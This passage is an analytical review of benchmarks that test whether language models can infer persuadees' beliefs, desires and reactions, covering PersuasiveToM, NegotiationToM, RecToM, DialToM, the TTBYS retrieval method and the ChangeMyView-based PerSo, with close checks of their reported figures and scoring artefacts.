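A persuader needs to follow the other person through the entire conversation, and whole-dialogue consistency comes closer to measuring this than accuracy on individual questions. GPT-4o answered every "persuadee belief" question correctly in 36% of dialogues. This is roughly what its 80% accuracy on these questions implies, since each dialogue has about 4.9 of them and independent errors would leave about 34% of dialogues fully correct. With chain of thought, its accuracy was 83.6%, which implies 41%, and it answered every such question correctly in 45% of dialogues.

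Low consistency therefore mostly reflects the same error rate under stricter scoring, and is not evidence of a separate failure to keep track of people. These figures concern what the persuadee thinks of the persuader's attitude, and there are none for the more useful "persuader belief" questions.

Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the persuadee's desire from 50.1% to 68.7%, but puzzlingly, its reported consistency fell from 19.4% to 6.6%. With about 4.7 of these questions per dialogue, one can calculate the consistency each accuracy would imply if errors were independent.

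| Model | Accuracy on the persuadee's desire (%) | Implied consistency (%) | Reported consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-2.5-7B | 71.5 | 21 | 24.7 |
| InternLM-2.5-7B with chain of thought | 50.8 | 4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 20 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought | 66.3 | 15 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 50.1 | 4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 68.7 | 17 | 6.6 |

Yu and colleagues report desire consistency for five models, each with and without chain of thought. In the eight rows that don't involve GPT-4o, the reported figure is two to six points above the implied one, as one would expect if errors cluster slightly in difficult dialogues. The two GPT-4o rows don't fit this pattern, but both would if their consistency figures were swapped. The most likely explanation is a mix-up in the table. The reported numbers could be correct if GPT-4o with chain of thought spread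 its mistakes so evenly that nearly every dialogue contained at least one, while without it the mistakes were concentrated in fewer dialogues. But no other model showed this pattern, and it would be unwise to conclude from these two numbers that reasoning step by step makes a model worse at tracking people's desires throughout a dialogue.

People got every desire question right in 61.1% of dialogues. Yu and colleagues say that the students worked through 50 dialogues, but 50 dialogues can't produce that figure, because each one counts for 2%. Eleven dialogues out of 18 would. If the human score is based on so few, one more success or failure would change it by more than five points. That would not close the gap between people and GPT-4o, but the exact size of the gap means little.

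### Negotiations between people

Two other benchmarks use conversations that people actually had, which removes the worry about a standard plot. The earlier one, *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Jiayang and colleagues, 2024), uses 395 dialogues from an experiment in which pairs of people played neighbours at a campsite and bargained over extra packages of food, water and firewood. Each participant received a ranking of the three goods beforehand and tried to get more of the ones at the top. Bargaining isn't quite persuasion, but the participants often try to persuade each other. One argues, for instance, that the other lives close to the forest and won't need firewood.

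Desire here means a participant's ranking of the goods, and belief means what that participant thinks the other's ranking is. An answer is correct only if the high, medium and low rankings are all correct. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 62.8% of desires and 57.6% of beliefs right, while people got 91.1% of both right.

Chan and colleagues had five graduate students label what the conversation had revealed so far, with "not given" for anything still unclear (kappa 0.79). They used these labels as the correct answers instead of the assigned rankings. Using the rankings would have made this a rare test against a known state of mind. The labels are reasonable for a test of recognition, because no reader could know a ranking that nobody had yet hinted at. But if someone pretended to need water, the label would record that need as real.

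Models had a lot of trouble with "Not given". They often named one of the goods when the conversation didn't yet contain enough information. For a persuader, this may be a worse mistake than getting a ranking slightly wrong, because the persuader won't see that it needs to ask. For example, if a model in Ines's place decides that Daniel's reason is rain before he has given one, it will argue about the weather instead of asking him.

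Part of GPT-4's shortfall had little to do with inferring what negotiators wanted, because its score also depended on how the question was asked. It scored 62.8% when one combined question asked for all three places in a negotiator's ranking, 40.0% when Chan and colleagues asked about each place separately, and 20.1% when they asked for a single ranked answer. With separate questions, GPT-4 might correctly put water first and food last, then answer that the conversation gave no information about the middle place, although only firewood was left. The conversations were the same each time, so a single percentage from this benchmark can't be taken as a measure of the model's ability to read negotiators.

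GPT-4's consistency score here was 13.7%, the share of dialogues in which it got every desire right. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 62.8% over about twelve utterances would leave fewer than 1% of dialogues fully correct, so the errors must be heavily concentrated in some dialogues. This is probably because a negotiator's ranking stays much the same once it has come out. A model that works it out early can keep giving the same answer, and one that gets it wrong will probably repeat the error. In PersuasiveToM the correct answer keeps changing, so early success helps less later on, and repeating an answer can lower the score.

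Intentions were much harder to infer. An utterance can have several of nine possible intentions, such as building rapport or pointing out that one doesn't need an item. The score is F1, which combines the share of chosen labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that were chosen. The best model, Claude 2.1 with chain of thought, scored 39.9%, against 83.8% for people. Models tended to choose too many intentions. When an answer counted only if desire, belief and intention were all correct at the same point in the conversation, no model scored above 3.7%, and people scored only 43.8%.

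Chan and colleagues also tested whether knowing the speakers' beliefs and desires helps models identify the negotiating strategy behind each utterance. When they gave models the human labels for belief and desire, GPT-4's F1 rose from 26.3% to 32.7%, and all the other models improved too. Correct information about what people want evidently helps models somewhat, at least in interpreting what people say, but the models in this experiment didn't have to infer that information themselves.

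### Recommending films

*RecToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2025) uses dialogues in which one person recommends films to another, the seeker. The seeker came for a recommendation and so needs less persuading than Alice, but in 253 of the 336 dialogues still turns down several films before accepting one. In the other 83, the seeker accepts none, which makes the collection slightly better than one in which persuasion always succeeds. Two doctoral students labelled the data, with a kappa of 0.79, and a third settled their disagreements.

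The results reverse the pattern in PersuasiveToM. GPT-4o correctly judged whether the seeker was likely to watch a film 92.3% of the time, but scored 74.7% on the recommender's beliefs about the seeker. The benchmarks use "desire" and "belief" for different tasks, as the table shows. The table lists scores without chain of thought, with the human score after the slash.

| Benchmark and model | Desire question | Score (%) | Belief question | Score (%) |
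|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o | How likely the persuadee is to accept (3 options) | 50.1 / 84.6 | What the persuader takes the persuadee's attitude to be (4 options) | 89.5 / 92.3 |
| Chan and colleagues, GPT-4 | A negotiator's ranking of three goods | 62.8 / 91.1 | What a negotiator thinks the other's ranking is | 57.6 / 91.1 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | Whether the seeker is likely to watch a film (2 options) | 92.3 / 98.3 | Who suggested the film, and whether the seeker has seen and liked it (7 options) | 74.7 / 96.8 |

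No single row shows whether models are better at inferring beliefs or desires, because the questions also differ in difficulty. Whether a question is labelled belief or desire, it is easier if it has two clear options than if it requires a model to combine several facts or place someone on a vague scale. The film question has no neutral option, and this alone might account for much of the difference between GPT-4o's 92.3% and its 50.1%. Across the benchmarks, people scored higher than the GPT model in all six comparisons, although by only three points in one of them.

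Li and colleagues asked about intentions at two levels of detail and counted an answer as correct only if it included all the right options and no wrong ones. For the seeker's remarks, GPT-4o scored 64.2% with four broad categories and 28.8% with sixteen narrow ones. Many of its wrong narrow answers still fell within the right broad category, such as when it identified a remark as a request but chose the wrong kind of request. People also found the narrow categories hard, scoring 59.9%, so some of these distinctions may not be worth making.

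A benchmark's design can inflate a model's score. PersuasiveToM and RecToM both include questions about whether a proposed strategy would be effective. GPT-4o scored 97.6% on these questions in PersuasiveToM but only about 33% in RecToM, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The PersuasiveToM questions always name the strategy that the persuader really uses, so a model can score well by approving every strategy. In RecToM the strategy is chosen at random, and many are poor choices. The models still approved the proposed strategy about 93% of the time and recognised only about 7% of the ineffective ones, so a persuader who used one of them to check a plan would almost always be told that the plan was good.

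### Chain of thought in the three benchmarks

Chan and colleagues found that chain of thought helped most models, although it raised GPT-4's desire score by only half a point. In PersuasiveToM, chain of thought improved predictions of the persuadee's desire for three of the eight models and worsened them for five. The largest changes were a gain of 19 points for GPT-4o and a loss of 21 for InternLM.

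In Li and colleagues' own test, chain of thought raised the belief score of all five models, four of them by about ten points or more, and lowered the desire score of all five by between two and twelve points. This pattern is more regular than their description of the benefits as "limited and inconsistent" suggests. Belief questions in RecToM require three facts: who suggested the film, whether the seeker has seen it, and whether the seeker liked it. Writing these down one at a time obviously helps. Judging whether someone is likely to watch a film is closer to forming a single overall impression, and a model that reasons at length may end up rejecting a correct one. This explanation is a guess, and GPT-4o's large gain on the persuadee's desire doesn't fit it very well.

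### Newer models

Ma and colleagues' test of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to a rerun of PersuasiveToM with newer models, but they used their own labels, so the scores can't be compared with those from 2025. *ToMELP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) presented a new theory-of-mind benchmark based on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that distinguishes persuasion by careful argument from persuasion by superficial cues.

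*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published figures for newer models on real persuasion. Part of its test uses PersuasionForGood, a collection of conversations in which one volunteer tries to get another to donate to charity. A model reads a passage of about 200 words and chooses one of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust in the other person. On these conversations Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.8%, GPT-5 95.3% and GPT-4.1 94.4%. These scores are better evidence than those on synthetic dialogues because the persuadees were real people whose decisions were not scripted.

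The gap between GPT-4o's 50.1% and these results is hard to attribute to two years of progress, because DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, also scored 98.8%. A model of the same name scored only 69.9% on beliefs in Li and colleagues' film dialogues, so the high scores in DialToM owe a good deal to its questions. GPT-4o wrote all the options, right and wrong, and 22 professional verifiers checked that exactly one was correct. Yadav and colleagues kept about 83% of the items after combining the verifiers' judgements. This filtering is sensible, but it tends to remove the ambiguous cases, where a persuader most needs help. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored only 34.5%, so the test does separate weak models from strong ones, but it leaves hardly any room to distinguish between the strongest models.

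The human baseline in DialToM isn't good evidence that models now read persuadees better than people do. Three crowd workers scored 24% on the persuasion dialogues, where random guessing would get 25%. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the effort of following long, specialised conversations and to lapses in attention. But the verifiers agreed closely on the answers to the same kind of question, which they couldn't have done if such questions were beyond ordinary readers. The crowd workers probably either didn't try very hard or misunderstood the task.

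Trust was the hardest state to recognise for several of the stronger models. Across persuasion, counselling and emotional support combined, GPT-5 scored 97.5% on desires and 95.4% on beliefs but 84.2% on trust. GPT-4.1 scored 78.1% on trust, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.3%. Trust matters to a persuader because an argument that would work from a friend may fail from a stranger. People rarely say that they don't trust the person they are talking to. Trust is also the state closest to Daniel's unspoken objection to Ines's driving.

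## Experiments with worked examples and reasoning steps

Without labelled examples, a model has to guess how the labellers chose between labels. To address this, Ma and colleagues developed TTBYS, which looks up labelled turns that resemble the current one and uses them to make its predictions. They published it in May 2026 along with ToM-BPD, their relabelled version of 504 PersuasiveToM dialogues. With TTBYS, a small open model matched GPT-5 at predicting desires and far outscored it at describing beliefs. It is less clear whether the labelled examples helped the model understand persuadees or only taught it to answer as the labellers would.

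### How ToM-BPD labels a turn

Each turn in ToM-BPD has a desire value and a list of short statements of what the persuadee believes, with an average of 1.89 statements per turn. Before correcting the drafted labels, volunteers had to study a tutorial and score at least 90% on a 25-turn test, which 8 of the 23 failed. The test also covered the persuader's strategy, but this failure rate among people who had just learned the rules suggests that careful reading alone isn't enough to produce these labels.

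The table follows Daniel through three turns under the written guidelines, which carry unanswered objections over:

| What happens | Beliefs in force | Desire |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel says he isn't sure the taxes can wait | Taxes may not wait (negative) | −1 |
| Ines describes the lake, and Daniel says it sounds lovely | Lake is lovely (positive), taxes may not wait (negative, carried over) | 0 |
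| Ines explains that the taxes will take an hour, and Daniel says a swim would be nice | Swim would be nice (positive) | 1 |

Carrying objections over is sensible because people rarely repeat them every time they speak, but it is hard to decide when the conversation has answered one. The guidelines require only that the later dialogue has "explicitly addressed or mitigated" the objection, so a labeller could remove the taxes from the list whether or not Daniel believed Ines. If he mentioned the swim only to be polite, the label of 1 does not match what he wants.

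### From desire to belief to strategy

Ma and colleagues built a library of 1,564 labelled turns from 404 of the dialogues and kept the other 100 dialogues, with 399 turns, for testing. For each new turn, the language model first writes a one- or two-sentence summary, calling the persuader x and the persuadee y. A much smaller model converts the summary into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then picks the five library turns whose lists are closest to the new turn's.

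Searching with the summary mainly improves predictions of desire. When the program searched with the raw dialogue instead, the desire accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 72.8% to 64.7%, while its belief accuracy fell by less than two points. This is probably because a raw dialogue about a lake retrieves dialogues about other outings, while its summary retrieves dialogues in which people behave similarly, such as by hesitating politely.

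The first prediction is the desire. The program works out what share of the five retrieved turns has each desire label, and mixes these shares with the probabilities that the model gives to the three answers:

P(desire) = α × P_model(desire) + (1 − α) × P_cases(desire)

In the main tests, α was 0.5, so both sources counted equally. Suppose Daniel says, "I guess the taxes could wait, and a swim might be nice." The model gives probabilities of 0.2 for unwilling, 0.5 for hesitant and 0.3 for willing. Of the five retrieved persuadees, one is labeled unwilling, one hesitant and three willing.

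| Desire | Model | Retrieved cases | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Hesitant | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Willing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

The answer changes from hesitant to willing. The program would have kept the model's own answer only if α had been above two thirds. Across three open models, accuracy was highest with α between about 0.4 and 0.6 and dropped substantially when the program used the retrieved labels alone.

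The model then predicts the belief. A new search considers only library turns labelled with the desire just predicted, so if that prediction is wrong, the examples show persuadees with a different desire from the actual one. This time the model sees the five retrieved dialogues and their belief labels, as in an ordinary few-shot prompt, except that the examples change at every turn.

Finally, the system chooses the persuader's next strategy from a list of nine. It uses the summary and the predicted belief to retrieve ten turns, then combines their labels, weighted 0.7, with the model's probabilities, weighted 0.3. The three steps together take about eight seconds per turn on one graphics processor.

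### Results on 399 turns

The table gives accuracy on desire, then on belief, in per cent. The two hypothesis methods, Hypothetical Minds and MetaMind, don't use the library.

| Model | Zero-shot | Chain of thought | Hypothetical Minds | MetaMind | TTBYS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 / 38.6 | 50.9 / 39.4 | 65.8 / 41.2 | 64.3 / 42.1 | 72.8 / 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.4 / 25.7 | 36.3 / 27.7 | 54.1 / 30.8 | 66.3 / 31.7 | 69.4 / 43.6 |
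| Mixtral-7B | 45.6 / 22.9 | 44.1 / 24.1 | 60.2 / 26.8 | 59.7 / 29.1 | 71.4 / 37.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.8 / 21.5 | 66.3 / 23.4 | 64.9 / 30.6 | 65.2 / 32.0 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 / 21.8 | 70.9 / 22.7 | 68.3 / 29.6 | 69.3 / 31.7 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 / 17.8 | 70.7 / 18.3 | 68.8 / 27.9 | 66.3 / 29.3 | not tested |

TTBYS raised Qwen3-8B's desire accuracy by 22 points, to about the level of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its lead over GPT-5 amounts to about five turns out of 399, which is too few to show that it is better. On belief, its lead over zero-shot GPT-5 is 32.8 points. (The abstract gives 22.80, which doesn't match the paper's own table.)

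Chain of thought changed little. It raised every model's belief score by at most two points. It raised desire scores for three models and lowered them for the other three. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro already reason before they answer, so telling them to think step by step may add nothing. The hypothesis methods had larger effects. They raised belief scores for all six models and gave the three small open models large gains on desire, but they lowered the desire scores of the other three.

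Without worked examples or reasoning steps, Qwen3-8B scored 38.6% on belief, well above GPT-5 and more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro, although both beat it easily on desire. It would be surprising if a model with eight billion parameters understood people's beliefs so much better than the strongest models of its day, so the scoring probably favours something other than understanding.

### What the belief score rewards

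GPT-5 scored 21.8% on beliefs. Each belief answer receives either zero or at least half a point, so GPT-5 received zero on at least 56% of turns. Under the main text's rule, which gives half a point for correct polarity alone, it identified the polarity correctly on at most about 44% of turns.

That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's desire score. The desire label depends only on whether the current beliefs are positive, negative or mixed, and GPT-5 chose the right label 71.6% of the time. So in at least 28% of turns, it chose the right label but described a belief that scored zero.

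The instructions could explain much of this. The zero-shot prompt specifies "a single-line natural language description of the persuadee's belief", but the correct answer often lists two beliefs. A model that follows the prompt literally will name the main objection and leave out the polite remark about the lake. Under the judge's instructions in the appendix, a prediction also gets no credit if the label is wholly negative and the predicted reason is wrong, even if the polarity is right. GPT-5 received neither the labelling rules nor any examples, while the Qwen3-8B system received five examples at every turn.

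GPT-5 was left out of the TTBYS tests because its token probabilities weren't available, but only the desire and strategy steps use them. The belief step needs only a prompt with examples, and GPT-5 could have been given the same five. Because it wasn't, the 32.8-point lead is between a model that had examples and one that didn't, so it can't establish which is better at inferring beliefs.

### Insight or the labellers' convention

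In one printed case, Mary wants her neighbour Tom to join a neighbourhood cleanup. Tom says he is busy and doesn't know whether he wants to spend his free time cleaning. Mary describes how much she enjoyed her first cleanup and tells him that many neighbours have signed up. He replies that it sounds like a good cause and that it might be nice to meet some of the neighbours.

Tom's belief is labelled "the event is interesting." Gemini 3 Pro's answer was that Tom sees a worthy cause and a good opportunity to meet neighbours, which is almost exactly what he had just said. Ma and colleagues count this against the model because the label doesn't mention neighbours. TTBYS's answer matches the label word for word, but Gemini's would be more useful to Mary.

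GPT-5 predicted that Tom still didn't want to give up his limited free time. The labellers judged that Mary had already dealt with that objection, but Tom never said she had, and some readers would agree with GPT-5.

Such wording can come from the retrieved examples, as in the other printed case, where Mary urges John to study online privacy. TTBYS predicted that John finds digital infrastructure "interesting" and is uncertain about the benefit of studying online privacy, but John had said only that he was focusing on infrastructure. One of the five retrieved examples is about Bob, who would rather watch the game than join a community tree planting event, and its label begins with a statement that the event is interesting. The model seems to have copied both the form and the vocabulary of that label.

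The method also needed few examples to choose from. With a library of only 100 dialogues, Qwen3-8B scored 51.8% on belief, achieving about four fifths of the gain it made with the full library. If the benefit came from finding persuadees with the same worries as the current one, a library four times as large should have helped more. Ma and colleagues describe the retrieved cases as patterns that the model imitates.

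For desire, the model never sees the examples, so it doesn't learn from them. The program uses the labels of similar turns to correct the model's probabilities afterward. This correction is useful if other people label future turns the same way. In John's case, four of the five retrieved turns had the label −1, which changed the answer from hesitant to unwilling.

Labels can raise a model's strategy score without giving it any insight. TTBYS raised Qwen3-8B's score from 21.4% to 39.8%, while GPT-5 scored 22.8%. But almost 30% of the strategy labels in ToM-BPD mark the persuader as simply expressing a view. If the test dialogues have a similar mix of strategies, a program that always chose this one would beat every model that didn't use the library, the best of which scored 28.2%.

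Taken together, this evidence suggests that a large part of the belief gain, and perhaps most of it, comes from learning the annotators' conventions. That is an inference, because the experiment has no condition that separates the two explanations. The case for desire is weaker. Hypothetical Minds raised Qwen3-8B from 50.4% to 65.8% without the library, so about two thirds of the improvement was available to a model that reasoned in a more structured way. (The paper doesn't print the prompts for that method, which may have conveyed some of the labelling rules.)

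A few inexpensive experiments would do much to explain the gap. Researchers could give GPT-5 the page of written guidelines, show Qwen3-8B five randomly chosen examples, or ask people to judge which description of Tom is more accurate without showing them the label. If GPT-5 caught up after reading the guidelines, the original gap would have had little to do with understanding persuadees.

### What else examples can teach

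Earlier research on few-shot prompts gives some reason to expect this. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates recognising a task the model has already learned from learning a new rule that connects inputs to labels. A model can recognise the task from film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", even if it ignores which label goes with which review. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones lowered performance only slightly. Most of the benefit came from showing the model what the inputs looked like, which labels were possible and how to format the answer.

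Those experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may learn unfamiliar rules more readily. Still, the distinction fits TTBYS well. A model can learn the form of a belief label from almost any example, which would explain why a small library was nearly as good as a large one. But the rule that "not sure" means unwilling conflicts with the ordinary meaning of the words, so the model has to learn it from how remarks are paired with labels.

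The negotiation benchmark by Chan and colleagues shows a similar pattern in real conversations. They gave six models, all now several generations old, four worked examples for desires and beliefs and seven for intentions. The examples raised every model's intention score, including GPT-4's, which went from 29.8% to 35.1%. The intention question has nine categories, and knowing how the labellers use each one matters most there. Results on beliefs were mixed, with Claude 1.3's score rising from 23.2% to 30.7% and GPT-4's falling from 57.6% to 52.1%. GPT-4's desire score hardly changed. A negotiator's ranking of food, water and firewood depends less on labelling conventions, so a strong model had less to learn from the examples.

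Experts can also disagree about whether someone is coming round to a proposal. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor tries to draw out a client's own reasons for a change, such as drinking less. In *Evaluating motivational interview quality using large language models and hidden Markov models* (Lim, Jung and Kim, 2025), GPT-4o classified each client remark as towards change, neutral or away from change. It saw only the conversation up to that point, and was given instructions but apparently no labelled examples. It matched the expert label 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. When ten experts labelled the same seven transcripts, the kappa between them was only 0.47.

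The two kappas suggest that GPT-4o agreed with an expert about as well as another expert would, but they come from different sets of transcripts, so they don't show that GPT-4o is better than the experts. Lim and colleagues' prompt puts ambivalence under "away from change", much as ToM-BPD counts uncertainty as negative. Where trained people agree only moderately, a model that reproduces one group's labels very accurately may be learning that group's habits. Ma and colleagues report neither a kappa for their labels nor a human score on their test, so it is unclear how close 72.8% is to the agreement between two careful readers.

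### Answered questions and reminders

The most recent comparison uses short stories instead of persuasion dialogues, but it tests worked examples more directly. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave three fairly small open models (7 to 20 billion parameters) questions from four theory-of-mind tests, with and without answered examples.

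| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 51.5 → 59.8 | 69.4 → 62.4 | 57.6 → 66.7 |
| Hi-ToM | 41.4 → 60.3 | 40.7 → 60.6 | 32.6 → 39.5 |
| OpenToM | 42.5 → 56.4 | 40.5 → 60.4 | 35.6 → 28.9 |
| DynToM | 19.7 → 32.6 | 35.7 → 39.9 | 13.0 → 13.3 |

Examples helped in ten of the twelve comparisons, often by a lot. However, as Saxena and colleagues acknowledge, the examples in three of the tests were answered questions about the same story or characters as the new question, so they could give away facts as well as show how to answer.

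SimpleToM tests models on stories about someone who lacks a piece of information, such as a shopper who picks up an item with a hidden defect. Llama correctly said whether the character knew the relevant fact 99.4% of the time, but predicted what the character would do next only 28.9% of the time. When Llama was first shown a similar story with a question about behaviour already answered, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy on whether the character's action was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Both questions depend on what the character knows, so both scores should have risen if the example had taught Llama to take that into account. It seems more likely that Llama learned how to answer questions about behaviour.

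A reminder worked almost as well as the example. The model first answered whether the character knew about the defect, and the prompt then repeated this answer before asking about behaviour. Llama's accuracy rose from 28.9% to 63.2% without any labelled cases. SimpleToM, which Saxena and colleagues cite, had earlier found a rise from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o. These models had inferred the state of mind but didn't use it until the prompt repeated it. This supports TTBYS's practice of writing each inference into the next prompt. A system that works out that Daniel is worried about his taxes should probably be shown that conclusion again before it predicts what he will do.

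DynToM comes closest to persuasion because its characters change their minds over five scenes. Its questions have seven or eight options, so guessing scores about 14%. Answered questions about the characters' states of mind helped Llama substantially, Qwen a little and GPT-oss hardly at all. In a further test, Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of each character's correct belief, emotion, intention and action in every scene, but Qwen scored only 42.2%, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%. This information was therefore not enough for these models to work out how and why a character's thinking had changed, which a persuader has to do to know which of its arguments is working.

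General instructions to reason don't reliably help. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) tested models on choosing what to say to change several people's states of mind over a conversation. Chain of thought raised the average score by only 0.9 points. It helped Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B but hurt GPT-4o and Mixtral 8×7B. The paper explains that models reason about each stage separately and lose track of how a remark now will affect the group later. The reminder in SimpleToM was more specific because it supplied the one inference that the next answer depended on.

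### TTBYS in conversation with volunteers

Ma and colleagues also tested whether their system could hold a persuasive conversation. Six volunteers each devised five topics and played the persuadee against three persuaders: GPT-5 with a plain prompt, GPT-5 with chain of thought, and Qwen3-8B with TTBYS. Five graduate students with a background in linguistics then compared the systems turn by turn. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the first or the second system. The rest were ties.

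| Comparison | Uncovering the persuadee's state of mind | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| TTBYS against GPT-5 | 55.2 to 26.5 | 42.8 to 26.3 |
| TTBYS against GPT-5 with chain of thought | 45.2 to 29.4 | 42.5 to 36.3 |
| GPT-5 against GPT-5 with chain of thought | 34.9 to 50.1 | 32.2 to 38.8 |

The annotators' conventions matter less here, because the students judged replies to a person and didn't compare them with belief labels. This result is therefore better evidence that TTBYS helps than the static scores are. Chain of thought also did better than it had on the labelled turns. Its prompt told GPT-5 to consider the user's traits, preferences and constraints, while the plain prompt asked only for concise and straightforward persuasion. Some of chain of thought's advantage over plain GPT-5 may come from this difference in instructions.

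Ma and colleagues conclude that perceiving the persuadee's state of mind more accurately leads directly to better persuasion. The experiment can't establish this, because TTBYS gave its persuader a strategy as well as the predicted desire and belief. Testing a version with the strategy but without the two predictions would show what the predictions contributed. The system's advantage was smallest in conversations that called for empathy, of which its library has few examples. It also scored slightly lower than plain GPT-5 on staying consistent with the conversation, and Ma and colleagues suspect that material from the retrieved examples sometimes appeared in the replies.

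The students judged how persuasive the replies seemed, not whether they persuaded anyone. In the printed conversations, a persuadee playing a first-year student raises nearly the same doubts about joining a gym with all three systems. The persuadee is still worried about the schedule at the end of the GPT-5 conversation and still unsure at the end of the chain-of-thought one. With TTBYS, the persuadee's last words are "Okay, maybe I'll think about it", which could be a change of mind or a polite way to end the conversation.

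## Forecasts of how real people will respond

To choose her next argument, Ines has to forecast how Daniel will react to it. Most of the tests so far let the model read the reply it was judging. The best evidence on forecasting comes from PerSo (2026), in which Zamani and colleagues hide the persuadee's reply in real debates from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum.

### Predicting the next reply on ChangeMyView

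On ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view changes can award a "delta" to the comment that changed it. Zamani and colleagues selected threads from January 2024 to October 2025 in which the poster had replied to two people and awarded a delta to only one of them. The winning comment also had to have more upvotes than the losing one, and both replies had to be at least 100 tokens long. They drew 200 of the 872 qualifying threads at random, which gave them 400 short dialogues.

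The model sees the original post and one comment, then answers three four-option questions, one each on the poster's next belief, emotion and intent. In one example, the comment is about medical progress, and the poster concedes that medicine needs to advance further but keeps a broader worry about well-being. The correct belief option has to include both the concession and the remaining worry, so predicting it is harder than predicting the one-word attitudes in PersuasiveToM.

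The table gives the percentage of correct answers, without extended reasoning for Qwen and DeepSeek.

| | Belief | Emotion | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.0 | 20.5 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 37.3 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.0 | 39.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 80.5 | 41.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 80.5 |
| Three people, average | 70.0 | 60.0 | 72.5 |
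| Three people, best score | 85.0 | 65.0 | 85.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, beat the average person on belief and intent and came within a point on emotion. One computer science student scored highest on all three, ahead of Sonnet. But each student answered only 40 questions of each kind, so one question is worth 2.5 points, more than the two points by which Sonnet trailed the top student on belief. Another student got only half the belief questions right. With so few people, the averages depend heavily on who took part, so we can conclude at most that Sonnet forecasts about as well as a capable student.

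Emotion was the hardest question for every model, probably in part because its labels are less reliable. The same three students later read the hidden replies and chose the option that best described each one. They agreed almost perfectly on belief (kappa 0.91) and fairly well on intent (0.71), but any two of them agreed on emotion only 70% to 75% of the time (0.62). When people who have read a reply disagree about its emotion, even a good forecast will sometimes be marked wrong.

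PerSo has no questions about desire. Its intent questions are about what the poster means to do in the next message, such as qualify the original claim. They reveal little about whether a model can infer if someone wants to do what is proposed, such as go to the lake. Each dialogue also ends after one comment, so PerSo can't test whether a model can track a person's state of mind over several turns.

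Zamani and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 with and without extended reasoning before the answer.

| Size (parameters) | Belief | Emotion | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.0 → 63.5 | 25.3 → 25.0 | 60.8 → 60.5 |
| 35 billion | 71.8 → 69.8 | 35.8 → 41.3 | 73.8 → 66.5 |
| 397 billion | 80.5 → 79.0 | 41.0 → 48.8 | 75.0 → 74.5 |

Reasoning slightly lowered accuracy on belief in all three model sizes and raised accuracy on emotion in the two larger ones. Each loss on belief was six to ten questions out of 400, so any one of them could be chance. The gains on emotion, of 22 and 31 questions, are less likely to be. Zamani and colleagues suggest that people state beliefs openly, so reasoning only complicates matters, while emotions depend on subtle cues that reward closer thought. This explanation is less convincing here than it would be in a recognition test, because the model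 can't see the message in which the poster states the belief.

### What surface cues achieve

Zamani and colleagues tested whether a model could do well on such questions by matching words or picking up on style. They used a small program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and had it always choose the option most similar to the visible dialogue. It scored 21% on belief, 23% on emotion and 12% on intent. Guessing gets 25%, so they conclude that choosing by similarity doesn't help.

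The 12% is so low that it suggests the opposite shortcut, picking the least similar of the four options. On intent, this would score 49.2% without any understanding of the speakers, only about five points below Gemma 3 4B. The pattern probably comes from the instructions for writing the options, which kept correct answers abstract and tied wrong ones to the context of the dialogue. The larger models score well above 49.2%, so they can't be relying on this cue alone. Giving a model the four options without the dialogue would show how often it can find the correct answer from the wording alone.

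The benchmark also has a task without written answer options, in which the model reads the post and both comments and picks the comment that won the delta. The correct answer comes from the persuadee, who has said publicly which comment worked. Always choosing the longer comment gets 65.5% right. Simple classifiers trained on 14 features of the text, such as length and sentiment, scored between 62.5% and 68%. Qwen3.5-397B scored 76%, Sonnet 4.6 71.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 62%, which is worse than always choosing the longer comment. The three students scored 40%, 65% and 75% on twenty pairs.

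Length doesn't explain all of Qwen's success. Qwen's score fell to 71.3% when Zamani and colleagues removed the 33 pairs in which the winning comment was at least about five times as long as the losing one. But the length rule got all of those pairs right, so it would score only 58.7% on the remaining 167, and Qwen's lead over it would grow from 10.5 points to 12.6.

Qwen may not have been judging what would persuade this particular poster. The winning comment always had more upvotes, so a model could do well by choosing the argument that most readers would like. Hiding the original post would help to distinguish between these possibilities. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best of three DeepSeek models at forecasting belief, emotion and intent but the worst at picking the winning comment, so forecasting the persuadee's reaction well doesn't guarantee choosing a good argument.

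### Who decides what the poster felt

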